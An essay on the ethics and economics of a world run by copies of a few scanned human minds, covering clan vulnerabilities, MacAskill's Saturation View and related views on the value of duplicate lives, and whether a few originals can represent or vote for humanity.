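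The uniformity of the potato crop was only one cause of the Irish famine. Blight also ruined potatoes elsewhere in Europe, where far fewer people died because fewer depended on a single food. Poverty and inadequate government relief made the Irish losses much worse. Planting more varieties might not have saved the harvest, because other potatoes of the time were also vulnerable. Similarly, a population made up of several clans could still be vulnerable if the clans had related flaws.

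In the first half of the 20th century, the banana export trade relied on a variety called Gros Michel. Panama disease, which is caused by a soil fungus, spread from plantation to plantation, and by the 1960s exporters had switched to Cavendish, a variety that resisted it. Cavendish now makes up almost half of the world's banana harvest and nearly all exports, but it is vulnerable to a newer strain of the fungus, which had reached Colombia by 2019.

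The banana trade survived because growers had a different clone to plant. A store of healthy Gros Michel shoots would not have helped, since they would have caught the same disease in the same soil. A clan's saved states have the same limitation. They would protect it against accidents, deletion and bad training, because its members could return to a state saved before the damage. But if John has always been vulnerable to a certain kind of deception, every saved copy of him would be vulnerable to it too.

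A thief who stole one copy of John could try a fraud on it thousands of times, restarting it after each failure, and then use the successful version on every copy of John in the economy.

### How well clans could protect themselves

Clans could also use such experiments to find their weaknesses first. In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, Branwen describes a biological clan as a permanent study of one kind of person. Its members would know from birth which illnesses to expect, and its teachers would know which mistakes pupils were likely to make. Branwen estimates that a clan could run 10 to 100 times as many experiments as an organisation that recruited the same number of random people, because clones vary less and each experiment needs fewer participants.

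Emulations could do better still, because researchers could start two copies from the same saved state, change one thing for one of them, and attribute any later difference to that change. A clan's size would help too. An ordinary person with a one-in-a-million weakness has nobody to learn it from. But if a fault disabled one copy in a million each year, the largest clan in the example, with 134 billion members, would see 134,000 cases a year and could probably find a cause or a warning sign.

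Self-study works best on problems that have already occurred or that somebody has thought to test for, and clan members might all overlook the same thing. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. If they are copies that always overlook the same errors, all three will miss one in ten. Real copies would fall somewhere in between, especially if they had different training, but a clan would still benefit from letting outsiders look for its faults.

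A clan would have reasons to keep what it learned about itself secret, since rivals could exploit its weaknesses and publishing a remedy might help its competitors. Branwen expects clans to guard such knowledge as trade secrets, which would slow progress for everybody. He jokes that scientists in a clonal world could cure cancer in "Mikes", as ours can in mice, and much of what one clan learned might not be useful to others anyway.

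Some disasters would destroy copies whether or not they had flaws. Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few huge, dense cities. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Seth Baum points out that a few large bombs could therefore wipe out the whole population. But he says fast minds might also handle threats such as climate change and nuclear weapons better than we do, and he does not claim to know which effect would be larger.

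A bomb that destroyed a city would kill a billion different people as surely as a billion copies, so having more originals would not protect the city. A population with few originals would be easier to restore. Copies of a thousand scans could be stored in vaults on every continent, while a backup of eight billion people would need eight million times as much storage. But the backups would have to be kept up to date, because at the speed of Hanson's typical worker, a day-old backup would be missing almost three years of experience. The survivors would also need working computers to run the scans on.

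### Copying the best while still producing new minds

Lederberg thought that human cloning would appeal to anyone who wanted more people with exceptional abilities, because it avoids the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. Researchers had not yet cloned a mammal, but the Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972) reported that they had cloned frogs by replacing the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell.

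In his 1966 paper, Lederberg considered using sexual reproduction to try out new types and cloning to multiply the best. He warned that plants that reproduce only by cloning tend to be evolutionary dead ends. They do well while their surroundings stay the same, but may lack the variety to adapt when conditions change. He thought it debatable whether even a humanity of millions of different clones would have enough variety for every future contingency, and Hanson's scenario has only a thousand clans. Lederberg suggested that mixing cloning with sexual reproduction might combine their benefits.

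Lederberg (1967) explained in *Crossbreeding Is Nature's Device to Speed Evolution* that the mixing matters because some genes are useless or even harmful alone and become valuable only in combination with others, just as a good eye is useless without a brain region to process its signals. Employers who judge people by present performance could not spot someone whose children might be extraordinary.

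An economy of emulations could follow Lederberg's mixture by copying proven workers while people kept having children, some of whom would later become originals. But children born during Hanson's short era would grow up too late to join it, so any new minds would have to come from the billions of people already alive. Stored scans of people whom no employer wanted would be the reserve, like the collections that plant breeders keep.

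Employers would also lose little output by using more than one clan. With the spread in productivity assumed earlier, an employer that divided its jobs equally among copies of the ten best of a million candidates would produce about 4% less than one that hired only copies of the best. If the clans' flaws were unrelated, they would then almost never disable the whole workforce at once.

Competition would discourage even this. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite an analysis of companies in 18 industries, in which firms with strong, uniform cultures did well in stable markets but lost out to more flexible and diverse firms in volatile ones. An employer that gave up 4% of its output for the sake of variety would be at a disadvantage in every stable year, and might go out of business before the shock arrived.

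## Whether more copies of the same people make a better world

If copies of a thousand people ran a safe, rich and inventive economy, someone might still think the world worse for containing so few kinds of people. Philosophers defended similar views long before anyone thought of copying minds. The 13th-century theologian Thomas Aquinas held that an angel is better than a stone, but that a universe of angels and other things is better than a universe of angels alone. He thought God made many kinds of creatures because no single creature could express all of God's goodness. In his *Theodicy* (1710), Leibniz remarked that nobody would think it reasonable to fill a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil.

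Leibniz's example of duplicate Virgils in a library fits books better than people. The library's owner has no use for a second copy, although a thousand schoolchildren could each use one. A book is good only for its readers, but a copy of John has a life that can be good for him, and he may enjoy it just as much if a billion others have similar lives. Anyone who argues against copying people has to explain why a life that is good for the person living it would add less to the world because other lives resemble it.

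### A world of copies and a world of different people

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a population axiology, a theory that ranks possible populations as better or worse, in *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney. He begins by describing two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and hardly any two people are alike in body, personality, interests or achievements. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives through the same events.

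MacAskill finds Variety better. But nearly all theories of population accept two principles that together favour Homogeneity:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same people, and everybody is at least as well off in one as in the other and somebody is better off, then that world is better.
- **Anonymity:** if two worlds contain the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

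Welfare here means how good a life is for the person living it. Suppose that three people in Variety have welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10, and that we then raise the first two to 10 while leaving their lives otherwise as different as before. Pareto implies that this improves the world. The improved world has three people at 10, as does a Homogeneity world of three, so Anonymity implies that the two worlds are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than the original Variety.

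MacAskill thinks the value of a population depends on more than its levels of welfare. On his view, three different lives at welfare level 10 can be better than three copies of one life at level 10, so Anonymity fails. Pareto also fails in cases where making people better off makes them more alike. He keeps both principles for comparisons in which the kinds of life stay the same.

The choice would become practical if engineers could find the mind that gets the most welfare from a given amount of computing and then copy it without limit. Total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their sum of welfare, implies that the whole computing budget should go to these copies. Ranking worlds by average welfare or by equality would give no reason against this, because the copies would all be equally well off. Hanson's employers would select for output instead of welfare, but they would end up with a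 similar population.

### Four reasons to value variety

MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has yet felt. It never happens, because some other moment is very slightly better and the world uses its resources to repeat that one. He regards this as a tremendous loss. The example makes his intuition vivid, but it gives people who don't already share it little reason to adopt it.

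He also appeals to choices within one life. A person who could live for an extremely long time would probably not want to relive her single best moment forever, even if she were guaranteed never to get bored. Some philosophers, including C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, have proposed judging a world by imagining that we would live every life in it. By that test, anyone who wants variety in a long life should also want it across different people.

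But copies don't remember one another's lives, so we should compare them to a person whose memory is wiped between moments. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MacAskill's reply to critics, *The Saturation View*, says that someone with no memory of either experience should choose the better one each time. Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's (2026) forum post *The Saturation View*, doubts that we can really imagine away boredom, because nothing in human experience is like that. Once we add the memory loss, the preference for variety looks much weaker.

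Other goods do seem to lose value through repetition. Michelangelo's *David* matters more than any replica of it, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. MacAskill suggests that lives or experiences might also lose value when repeated. But a replica statue has no life that could go well, so its lower value is weak evidence about the value of a copied person.

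His remaining argument is that valuing variety helps with other problems in population ethics. The best known is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that, for any world of excellent lives, some much larger world of lives barely worth living would be better. Hanson's population could provide an example. If emulations working for near-subsistence pay had, on average, only 1% of the welfare of people alive today, a trillion of them would still have more total welfare than eight billion of us. Low pay need not make their lives that poor, but total utilitarianism would count the trillion as an improvement even if it did.

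### How the Saturation View values a world

MacAskill pictures every possible type of experience as a point in a landscape, where the distance between two points represents how different the experiences are. The points could also represent types of whole lives, but he leans towards experiences. How good an experience feels is not part of its type, so two experiences of the same type can have different levels of welfare.

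Each good experience adds intensity at its own point, in proportion to its welfare. It adds less at nearby points and none beyond a certain distance. A function φ then converts the total intensity at each point into a score between 0 and 1, which MacAskill calls illumination. Every addition raises the score, but later additions raise it by less and less, and it never quite reaches 1. He treats suffering separately in the same way, and subtracts it:

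value of a world = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

Here *s* is a point in the landscape, I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience there, C(s) limits how much that point can contribute, and μ measures the size of regions. The integrals add up the scores across the landscape. MacAskill assumes that the sum of C(s) over all points is finite, so there is an upper limit on how good any world can be.

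A small example in the draft has nine types of experience, arranged in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer squares are for experiences with appreciable welfare, and the centre is for experiences that are almost neutral. An outer experience spreads its welfare equally over its own square and every adjoining square, including diagonal ones. The function is φ(x) = x ÷ (x + 1).

MacAskill's sample population has two red experiences with welfare of 3 and 5, a purple one with 6, and a turquoise one with −4. Red is in a corner and reaches four squares, so its total of 8 adds 2 to each. Purple is in the middle of a side next to red and reaches six squares, including all four of red's, so it adds 1 to each. Four squares have an intensity of 3 and score 0.75 each, and two have an intensity of 1 and score 0.5 each, for a total of 4. Turquoise, in another corner, gives four squares a negative intensity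 of 1, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2. The value of this world is 4 − 2 = 2.

No single type reaches more than six squares, so the value of Homogeneity stays below 6 however many copies it contains, while Variety can approach 9. The difference is small when there is little welfare. Six units of welfare on one type in the middle of a side score 3, and the same six spread evenly over the eight outer types score about 3.5. With 60 units, the scores are 5.5 and 7.7.

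Almost neutral experiences light up only the centre square, so no number of them can be worth as much as 1. This blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. In the full theory, MacAskill also assumes that barely good experiences can reach only a limited part of the landscape. Lammens calls this "philosophical wishful thinking", because barely good lives might be at least as varied as excellent ones. The draft defends the assumption by arguing that some types of experience, such as creative insight, cannot be almost neutral. It also says that the map is meant to record variety worth having, so we can use our judgements about populations to help draw it, but this will not persuade anyone who doubts those judgements.

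### What the view implies for copy clans

A population of clans would be more varied than Homogeneity, because it would have a thousand different originals and each person's copies could lead different lives. John's copies start with the same mind, but one may spend 30 years teaching chess and another 30 years running a port. Under the Saturation View, such a population could therefore be almost as good as one of a trillion different people, or nearly worthless, depending on how quickly additional copies lose value and on what counts as a type.

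The following formula is an illustration added here, and does not come from MacAskill's draft. It treats each clan as one type, assumes that every mind is equally happy, and ignores any overlap between clans:

value of *n* copies = S × (1 − e^(−n/S))

S is the most that copies of one type can be worth altogether, measured in single lives. While the number of copies, *n*, is far below S, each new copy adds almost the value of a full life. When *n* equals S, the copies are worth 63% as much as *n* entirely different lives. The table shows the value of a trillion minds in 1,000 clans as a share of the value of a trillion minds all of different types.

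| S, the most one type can be worth | 1,000 equal clans | The 1,000-clan example, with unequal clans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million lives | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion lives | 63% | 33% |
| 10 billion lives | 95% | 63% |
| 1 trillion lives | Almost 100% | 99% |

MacAskill gives no figure for S. In the draft, he imagines that a type might need trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to get more than halfway to its limit. A clan of a billion would then lose almost no value through duplication. But in Forethought's short summary of *The Saturation View*, an experience adds less value once it has already occurred millions of times. With S at that scale, a clan of a billion could lose almost all its value.

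A clan's value also depends on the shape of the function. Another function in the draft stays nearly straight until it approaches its limit. With this function and S at a billion, a clan of a billion would be worth 93% of a billion different lives instead of 63%.

How finely we divide people into types can matter even more. Suppose S is a million and the clans are equal in size. If a whole clan is one type, the population is worth 0.1% as much as a trillion different minds. If each clan contains 100 types, one for each career its members follow, the figure rises to 10%. If each long-lived copy forms a type with its thousand spurs, it rises above 99.9%. A commenter on the forum version of *The Saturation View* points out that sufficiently complex experiences could all be unique. Their values would then add up, and the view would give the same answer as total utilitarianism. MacAskill can avoid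 this only by saying that many unique experiences are still close together on the map.

If experiences are the units, the identity and number of the originals would matter less, and what their copies do would matter more. A copy of John who teaches chess may have an afternoon more like that of a chess teacher from another clan than like that of the John who runs the port. Employers' habit of restarting workers from one saved state would also matter more, because a million accountants who start from the same rested state and spend an hour on the same routine task have almost the same experience.

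If each clan counts as one type, the view gives a strong reason to scan more people. Suppose that S is a billion and there is room for another billion minds. Doubling John's clan of a billion would add the equivalent of 233 million lives, while a billion copies of a new person would add 632 million. The new person's copies would add as much value as the extra Johns even if they were only about a quarter as happy.

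In a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that a wide range of human-inspired lives could achieve only a small fraction of possible value if there were no inhuman, AI or alien-like forms of life. If he is right, a thousand clans might be only slightly worse than a population copied from all eight billion of us, since both would lack those other forms of life. It might be better for a few clans to turn into minds that no human would recognise than for everyone alive to be scanned and stay the same.

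MacAskill also suggests that variety could be a moral public good. Many beings might each choose the same best life for themselves, yet all prefer that different groups live differently. Clans could face the same problem, because a clan that gave up work to make room for an unusual mind would bear the whole loss, while everyone who valued variety would share the benefit.

### Which copies count in full

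In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent had already separated the question of duplication from any effects that copies have on the rest of the world. He imagines a group of 21-year-olds dying of a disease that has left their brains intact. Researchers can scan their brains and emulate the rest of their lives in a rich simulated world sealed off from ours. They could run Alice's life *N* times, or the lives of *N* different people once each. Every run of Alice's life would use the same inputs and random numbers, and all the lives would be equally good.

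If each life is worth V, both plans are worth *N* × V. Running Alice repeatedly needs only one scan, so it would be cheaper and the researchers should choose it. Kent finds this conclusion hard to accept. He distinguishes replication inferiority, the view that *N* runs of Alice are worth less than *N* different lives, from replication futility, the view that they are worth no more than one run.

According to one argument, making more copies is futile because conscious experience might depend only on how a system processes information. It would then be unclear how many experiences a set of identical machines produces. For example, someone could split every wire in a computer lengthwise and describe the result as two computers. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks that duplicate brains have separate experiences.

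Kent's reasons for inferiority are less technical. He would be glad of an extra year of life as an emulation, but hardly more grateful if someone promised to run exactly the same year again elsewhere. He also thinks it unjust to give Alice *N* lives and everyone else none. This objection depends on all the runs being Alice. If each copy is a separate person, nobody has had more than one life, though everyone else has still lost the chance to be scanned.

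Members of a clan differ from one another, but Kent extends his argument to copies that are nearly identical. If two runs differed only in that a pixel in Alice's vision was briefly a different shade, they should be worth almost exactly as much as two identical runs. Anyone who discounts exact duplicates should therefore also discount spurs that start from one saved state and do the same hour's work. We would need a measure of how different two lives are to say how far the discount goes.

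Kent warns against applying any such measure to living people, because it could become an excuse to treat members of a disfavoured group as interchangeable. He suggests that a sensible measure might make the distance between any two humans now alive infinite for all practical purposes. The thousand originals would then count in full, and the dispute would concern only their copies.

In *Value Holism* (2011), Richard Yetter Chappell gives a more general reason for discounting duplicates. He argues that what a part adds to a whole can depend on the other parts. A second century may be as pleasant as the first but add less to a person's life, because she has already done most of what she wanted to do. He suggests that what a life adds to a world may also depend on the lives already there, and proposes a diversity principle, under which less distinct things count for less.

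He tests the principle with a digital person who is about to become 100 copies. Ninety-five will have the same future, and the other five will each have a different one. He asks whether she would prefer to improve the shared future or the five different ones. Total utilitarianism favours the 95 copies by 19 to 1 if the improvement is the same for everyone. Counting each distinct future once favours the other five by 5 to 1. Chappell notes that someone who discounts duplicates could still care about proportions, giving more weight to the future that 95% of the copies will have, without caring whether there are 100 copies or 1,000. Applied to clans, this would mean that making every clan ten times larger adds nothing, although the largest clan would still count for more than the smallest.

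Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* puts the question as a gamble. Suppose we all live in a simulation running on 100 identical sets of servers, and the organisation that pays for them is short of money. It can keep one set for certain, or accept a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. Each option leaves one copy on average, so a utilitarian who counts every copy should be indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one copy for certain, and takes this as a sign that extra identical copies add little.

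The Saturation View explains only a weak version of that preference. With the formula above and S at a million, keeping one copy is better than the gamble by about one part in 20,000. For keeping one copy to be more than 50% better, S would have to be about 100 or less, far lower than anything MacAskill suggests. People may instead prefer keeping one copy because the gamble carries a 99% chance that nobody is left. That would explain why indifference seems more reasonable to a commenter on Dai's post if 50 other copies are certain to survive elsewhere. Dai also sees a danger in the intuition, which seems to imply that we should hardly mind dying here if copies of us exist in other quantum branches or other possible worlds.

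On another account, identical experiences are a single experience. MacAskill finds this idea in Scott Alexander's story "Answer to Job", in which God gains nothing by creating a second person in exactly the same state of bliss. But on this account the slightest difference, such as the shade of an object in the background, would make the second experience count in full. The best future could then be a vast number of lives that differ only trivially. On the Saturation View, an exact copy and a nearly exact copy each add almost as much value as the first life, until very many similar lives exist.

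| View | Worth of a second, exact copy | Worth of a copy with a slightly different life | Worth of a trillion minds in 1,000 clans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Full | Full | The same as a trillion different minds at the same welfare |
| Identical experiences are one experience | Nothing | Full | Nearly full, because members differ |
| Kent's replication futility | Nothing | Almost nothing | Depends on how far copies diverge |
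| Chappell's diversity principle | Less than full | Slightly more than an exact copy | Depends on how distinct their lives are |
| Saturation View | Almost full | Almost full | Between 0.1% and almost 100% in the illustration |

Total utilitarianism is the only one of these views that needs no account of similarity. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, a paper in *Utilitas*, argues that additive views like this one follow from Pareto, Anonymity, continuity, the ability to compare any two populations and, most importantly, separability. Separability means that the comparison between two populations never depends on people whom the choice does not affect. Some additive views subtract a fixed amount from the welfare of every life. On those views, an extra emulation with a barely good life could make the world worse, whether or not it was a copy.

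### Objections to valuing variety

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that turning Homogeneity into Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off, so preferring Variety violates the Pareto principle. MacAskill replies that Variety is better because it has a better pattern of lives. He argues that if we could prefer a world only when it was better for somebody, we would also have to deny that art, knowledge or nature has value of its own. He adds that a person who chooses a varied life over endlessly repeating her best moment also accepts some worse moments for the sake of the whole.

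The comparison with a single life is weaker than the reply about art. A person who gives up a better moment gets the varied life in return, but somebody with less welfare in Variety gets nothing. MacAskill is willing to think of all beings as, in a sense, parts of one collective person. Someone who thinks each person's good matters for that person's own sake will see this as a reason to reject the view.

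Thornley's objection has less force when we are choosing whom to copy. If a company runs a billion copies of Mary instead of a billion more copies of John, nobody is worse off, because the extra Johns never exist. In discussing total utilitarianism, Chappell argues that people who never exist cannot complain about not being created, so any reason to create happy people must concern the world as a whole. Total utilitarians accept such reasons, so they cannot dismiss variety just because nobody would complain about its absence. But the objection regains its force once the copies exist and we are deciding which of them to help.

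Lammens suspects that we count variety twice. We imagine that life in Homogeneity would be dull, although everyone there is stipulated to have as much welfare as the best-off person in Variety. Once we fully accept that, he thinks, the preference for Variety disappears. Kent's experiment partly answers this, because Alice never meets or hears of her other selves and so cannot find them dull. Kent still thinks that a billion different people would be a better thing to create than a billion Alices. But people who have always lived where variety is useful may keep preferring it where it is useless, so his reaction doesn't settle the dispute.

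Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* agrees that varied lives are better, but argues that the Saturation View gives the wrong reason. Drawing on Mill and Humboldt, it argues that people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways. No theorist can work this out in advance, because the people who would discover it have not lived yet. If this is right, a population of clans loses something even when every member is happy, since copies of a thousand people would try fewer ways of living than the same number of distinct people. How much it loses would depend on whether the copies were free to experiment. A clan whose members could choose their own work might discover more than a more varied but closely supervised population.

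Other critics say that good lives already require different people. A reader commenting on Forethought's summary argues that the inhabitants of Homogeneity must either be deceived about whom they love or live in a duller world where everyone they meet is the same. Another reader, commenting on MacAskill's follow-up, suggests that if relationships are part of welfare and require some difference between people, ordinary theories would not recommend a world of identical individuals. They might recommend many copies of a whole community, which this reader finds much less troubling.

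This is a good objection to a world copied from one person, but a world copied from a thousand could easily meet it. A village of a thousand has room for friends, rivals and spouses from different clans, and Hanson expects each occupation to have several leading clans. If variety matters only because of relationships, a thousand originals may be nearly enough. Someone who objects to that number has to value differences between people who will never meet.

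Vitalik, another commenter, worried that the view would favour inequality. In a world where everybody has a moderately good life, it might be best to give extra resources to a few people so that a new kind of life, such as a wealthy tycoon's, can exist. MacAskill accepts that this could happen. But a larger income alone would not create a new type, because welfare is not part of a type. The person would have to live meaningfully differently. If the types stay the same, an unequal distribution is never better than an equal one with the same total.

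Clans make this concession more serious. Suppose that whole lives are the units, each clan is one type and S is 10 billion. A small benefit to a member of the largest clan, which has 134 billion people, would count for about 1/600,000 as much as the same benefit to somebody unique. The unique people might be biological humans who already own much of the economy. On this view, we should still help them before the copies, who work for barely more than the cost of their hardware. MacAskill gives a similar objection as one reason he prefers to count experiences: if we count lives, we should help very unusual people before ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people are worse off and would gain more.

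Tobias Häberli, commenting on MacAskill's forum post, objects to making a life's value depend on strangers. On that view, a deeply happy life might add almost nothing because enough similar people live on a planet we will never see. MacAskill answers that each experience affects only a tiny part of the landscape, so strangers affect the value of someone's life only if their experiences are very similar to that person's. This reply works for most ordinary cases but less well for clans, whose members are more alike than any strangers have ever been.

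The problem is harder in an infinite universe. If every type of experience already exists infinitely often somewhere, every part of the landscape has already reached its limit and nothing anyone does adds value. MacAskill's preferred response uses hyperreal numbers, which include numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction, so another happy life still adds an infinitely small amount of value. The choice between scanning a thousand people and scanning eight billion would then make only an infinitely small difference to the value of the universe.

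### When the copies suffer

Happiness and suffering differ most clearly in the case MacAskill calls cheap suffering. If the harm done by similar suffering also levels off, adding another tormented mind to a world that already has enough like it makes that world hardly any worse. If S is a million and each clan counts as one type, a billion miserable slaves from one clan would count as only a million. As Häberli says, torture is no less bad for the victim because somebody else has already suffered something similar. MacAskill considers this problem the strongest argument against his view.

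Chappell's diversity principle has the same difficulty. He considers the objection that, under his principle, torturing a billion people might be no worse than torturing one. He replies that ordinary victims differ in their memories and thoughts, and that our intuitions are less clear about duplicate brains in vats with identical experiences. But clan members are not exact duplicates, so his reply gives no reason to discount their suffering heavily.

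A supporter of the Saturation View could treat happiness and suffering differently. A commenter called JKM, who doubts that variety has value in itself, points out that few people would want to replace one torture with a slightly worse one for the sake of variety. MacAskill weakly feels that varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated, but he allows a version of the view in which all suffering is of one type. Variety among tortures would then make no difference, but if the total still has a limit, further suffering would still count for little near that limit.

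Removing the limit on suffering would solve that problem, but because goodness would still be limited, a tiny chance of enough suffering could then outweigh a near certainty of the best possible world. MacAskill prefers to keep a limit but set it astronomically high, and he thinks it natural for the limit on suffering to be higher than the limit on happiness.

For clans, a high limit on suffering would let even rare misery outweigh everyone else's happiness. Suppose one clan's happiness can count for at most a million lives and its suffering for at most a trillion. A clan of a billion would then make the world worse if more than about one member in a thousand were as miserable as the others were happy.

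## In what sense a few originals represent humanity

A population of copies could be happy and inventive and still have little to do with most of the people who were alive when it began. Someone might answer that the thousand originals represent everybody else. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin starts from the idea that to represent something is to make it present when it is absent, and she distinguishes several ways of doing this. A representative may resemble the absent people, as a map resembles a country, or symbolize them, as a flag does. A representative may also hold authority that people granted and can take back, or act in their interests and respond to their wishes.

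The claim that a few originals represent humanity could mean that they are a fair sample of it, that their copies are its descendants, that they are its deputies, or that they are heirs to what it made. Pitkin's idea of representation as resemblance covers the sample, and her ideas of representation as authority and as acting for others cover the deputies, but she has no category for descent.

### As a sample

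A sample doesn't have to be large to be good. If a lottery picked *n* people from the whole world, and a share *p* of humanity held some opinion, the share in the sample would fall within this margin of *p* about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For 1,000 people and an opinion that half of humanity holds, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. The formula doesn't depend on the size of humanity, so a thousand people chosen at random would represent eight billion about as well as they would represent one large city. If employers then copied all thousand equally often, the copies would at first answer almost any questionnaire much as we would.

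Unequal copying weakens the sample. Survey statisticians correct for respondents who count for more than others with a formula associated with Leslie Kish, which is equivalent to the one given earlier for the effective number of originals. In the 1,000-clan example, the effective sample is only 34 people, and the margin of error grows to about 17 points. If half of humanity thought it wrong to create a person who would live for an hour, the share of emulations who agreed could easily be 35% or 65%, even though a lottery had chosen the originals. Interviewing more emulations would hardly help. If 70% of the variation in an answer lay between clans, a poll of a million emulations would still have a margin of 14 points.

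A pollster could restore a three-point margin of error by questioning one member of each clan and counting the answers equally. That would recover the opinions of the originals, but elections and markets would still depend on the whole population, copies included.

The employers' method of choosing makes the originals less representative than either margin suggests. In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million mock ballots and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election. He carried 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had mailed its ballots largely to people with telephones and cars, and those who replied were not typical even of that group.

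Employers would select for productivity, which is a much stronger filter than owning a telephone. Suppose again that they copy only people more than three standard deviations above average in some ability, and that this ability has a correlation of 0.3 with sociability. About 85% of the originals would then be more sociable than the typical person today, compared with 50% in a fair sample. Choosing a million originals in the same way would not reduce this 35-point error.

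For traits that nearly everybody shares, neither the lottery nor the number of originals matters. When *p* is 100%, the margin of error is zero. One original would be enough to show that human beings use language, fear pain and grieve for their friends. A clan population could therefore represent what people have in common very well but badly misrepresent how they differ.

### As descendants

Critics of drafts of *The Age of Em* asked why they should care about a future not centred on them or their children. Hanson answers that parents may disown children who oppose their values strongly enough, but should first try hard to see things from the children's point of view. He asks readers to do the same for emulations before disowning "their plausible descendants".

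Comparing emulations to children works for the thousand people who were scanned. For everyone else, the emulations are other people's children. In ordinary populations this difference fades over time because family trees merge, and someone who lived long enough ago and still has living descendants is probably an ancestor of everyone alive. Copy clans don't merge, so if a ninth-century farmer's family produced no original, a trillion emulations could live for a million years and still be related to that family only through ancestors it shared with the originals.

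Something can descend directly from a person without representing humanity. In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without telling her. She died that October, but laboratories around the world still grow the cells, known as HeLa, and have produced far more of them than her body ever contained. The cells typically have 76 to 80 chromosomes instead of 46, and carry DNA from the virus that caused the tumour.

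In 1991, the biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed that HeLa cells were no longer *Homo sapiens* and named them as a new species, *Helacyton gartleri*. Discover's *No Longer Human* reports that the marine biologist Richard Strathmann put forward similar ideas in the same issue of *Evolutionary Theory*. He pointed out that the cells had crossed oceans, got into other cell cultures and outcompeted them. In his view, they differ from other single-celled organisms only in having come from a human being. Few biologists have adopted the new name, but whether or not HeLa is a separate species, the cells don't represent Henrietta Lacks, let alone the rest of humanity.

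HeLa cells aren't always a reliable stand-in for human cells either. Researchers reported in 2019 that the Zika virus, which infects people, can't multiply in them. Biologists of the 1950s and 1960s also thought they had grown many independent cell lines from different donors. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *HeLa Cell Line* reports that in 1968 Stanley Gartler revealed many of these were HeLa cells that had contaminated the other cultures. A census of emulations might overcount the originals in the same way if it recorded professions, accents and private languages but not which childhoods people remembered.

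Dogs carry an older example, a tumour whose cells pass from one animal to another during mating. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* traces every case to a single dog that lived about 11,000 years ago. *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* dates that dog to 4,000 to 8,500 years ago and relates it to Alaskan Malamutes. The tumour now infects animals in at least 90 countries, according to *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease*. Its cells have 57 to 59 chromosomes, compared with 78 in a dog's. The tumour is by far the most widespread remnant of that dog, but it can't behave like one. It also needs other dogs to live in, so it could not outlast them.

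The tumour's ancestry does not all come from one dog. At least five times, its cells have taken in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy and have their own DNA, from the animals they were infecting. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* suggests that a line of cells that only copies itself accumulates damaging mutations in its mitochondrial DNA and may need replacement mitochondria from outside to survive. Emulations copied with error-checking would not have that problem, but a clan that started from one person's mind would still gain knowledge from whomever its members worked with outside the clan.

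Emulations resemble their originals much more than HeLa resembles Lacks, because they remember being them and think as they did. But the clans would also resemble, to a lesser degree, people they didn't descend from. If a clan's members altered themselves until no human recognised anything in them, they would still descend from their original but would represent nobody. Descent might still create obligations, as it does in families. Hanson expects emulations to feel gratitude towards biological humans, though not respect.

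### As deputies

The founders of copy clans would be people who volunteered and whom employers wanted for their work. Hanson also expects the first people scanned to gain an advantage from being first. Nobody in this process would choose founders to speak for humanity, so they would not have the mandate that a deputy has.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give a more general reason why the mandate is missing. If nobody regulates the reproduction of digital minds, they argue, whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run will override the values of existing governments and electorates. They also doubt that consent would be enough protection, because an unusually compliant person could agree to be copied into an enormous exploited underclass, every member of which would have consented.

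The uncopied majority would not have consented to the copying. People ordinarily need no permission from their neighbours to have children, but the neighbours' consent matters once one person can produce enough children or copies to outvote them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, they argue, because some people would produce enormous numbers of children they couldn't support. If people could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would also change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".

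### How copyable people could vote

The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Bostrom worked, took up this problem in a project on democracy in a world of emulations. The forum post *Ideas wanted* invited suggestions on whether democratic government could survive there, and how much of it should. Hanson concludes that one vote per emulation works badly. For example, a clan could start a billion extra members when the polls opened, have them vote, and delete them an hour later. At the $100 a year assumed earlier for a mind at normal speed, this would cost about $11 million.

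Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed is feasible. Because the cost of running a mind rises in proportion to its speed, a clan that divided the same hardware among a thousand slower voters would gain no voting power. Officials would have to know how fast every mind was running, and Hanson accepts that this requires intrusive monitoring. The rule also makes political power roughly proportional to spending on hardware.

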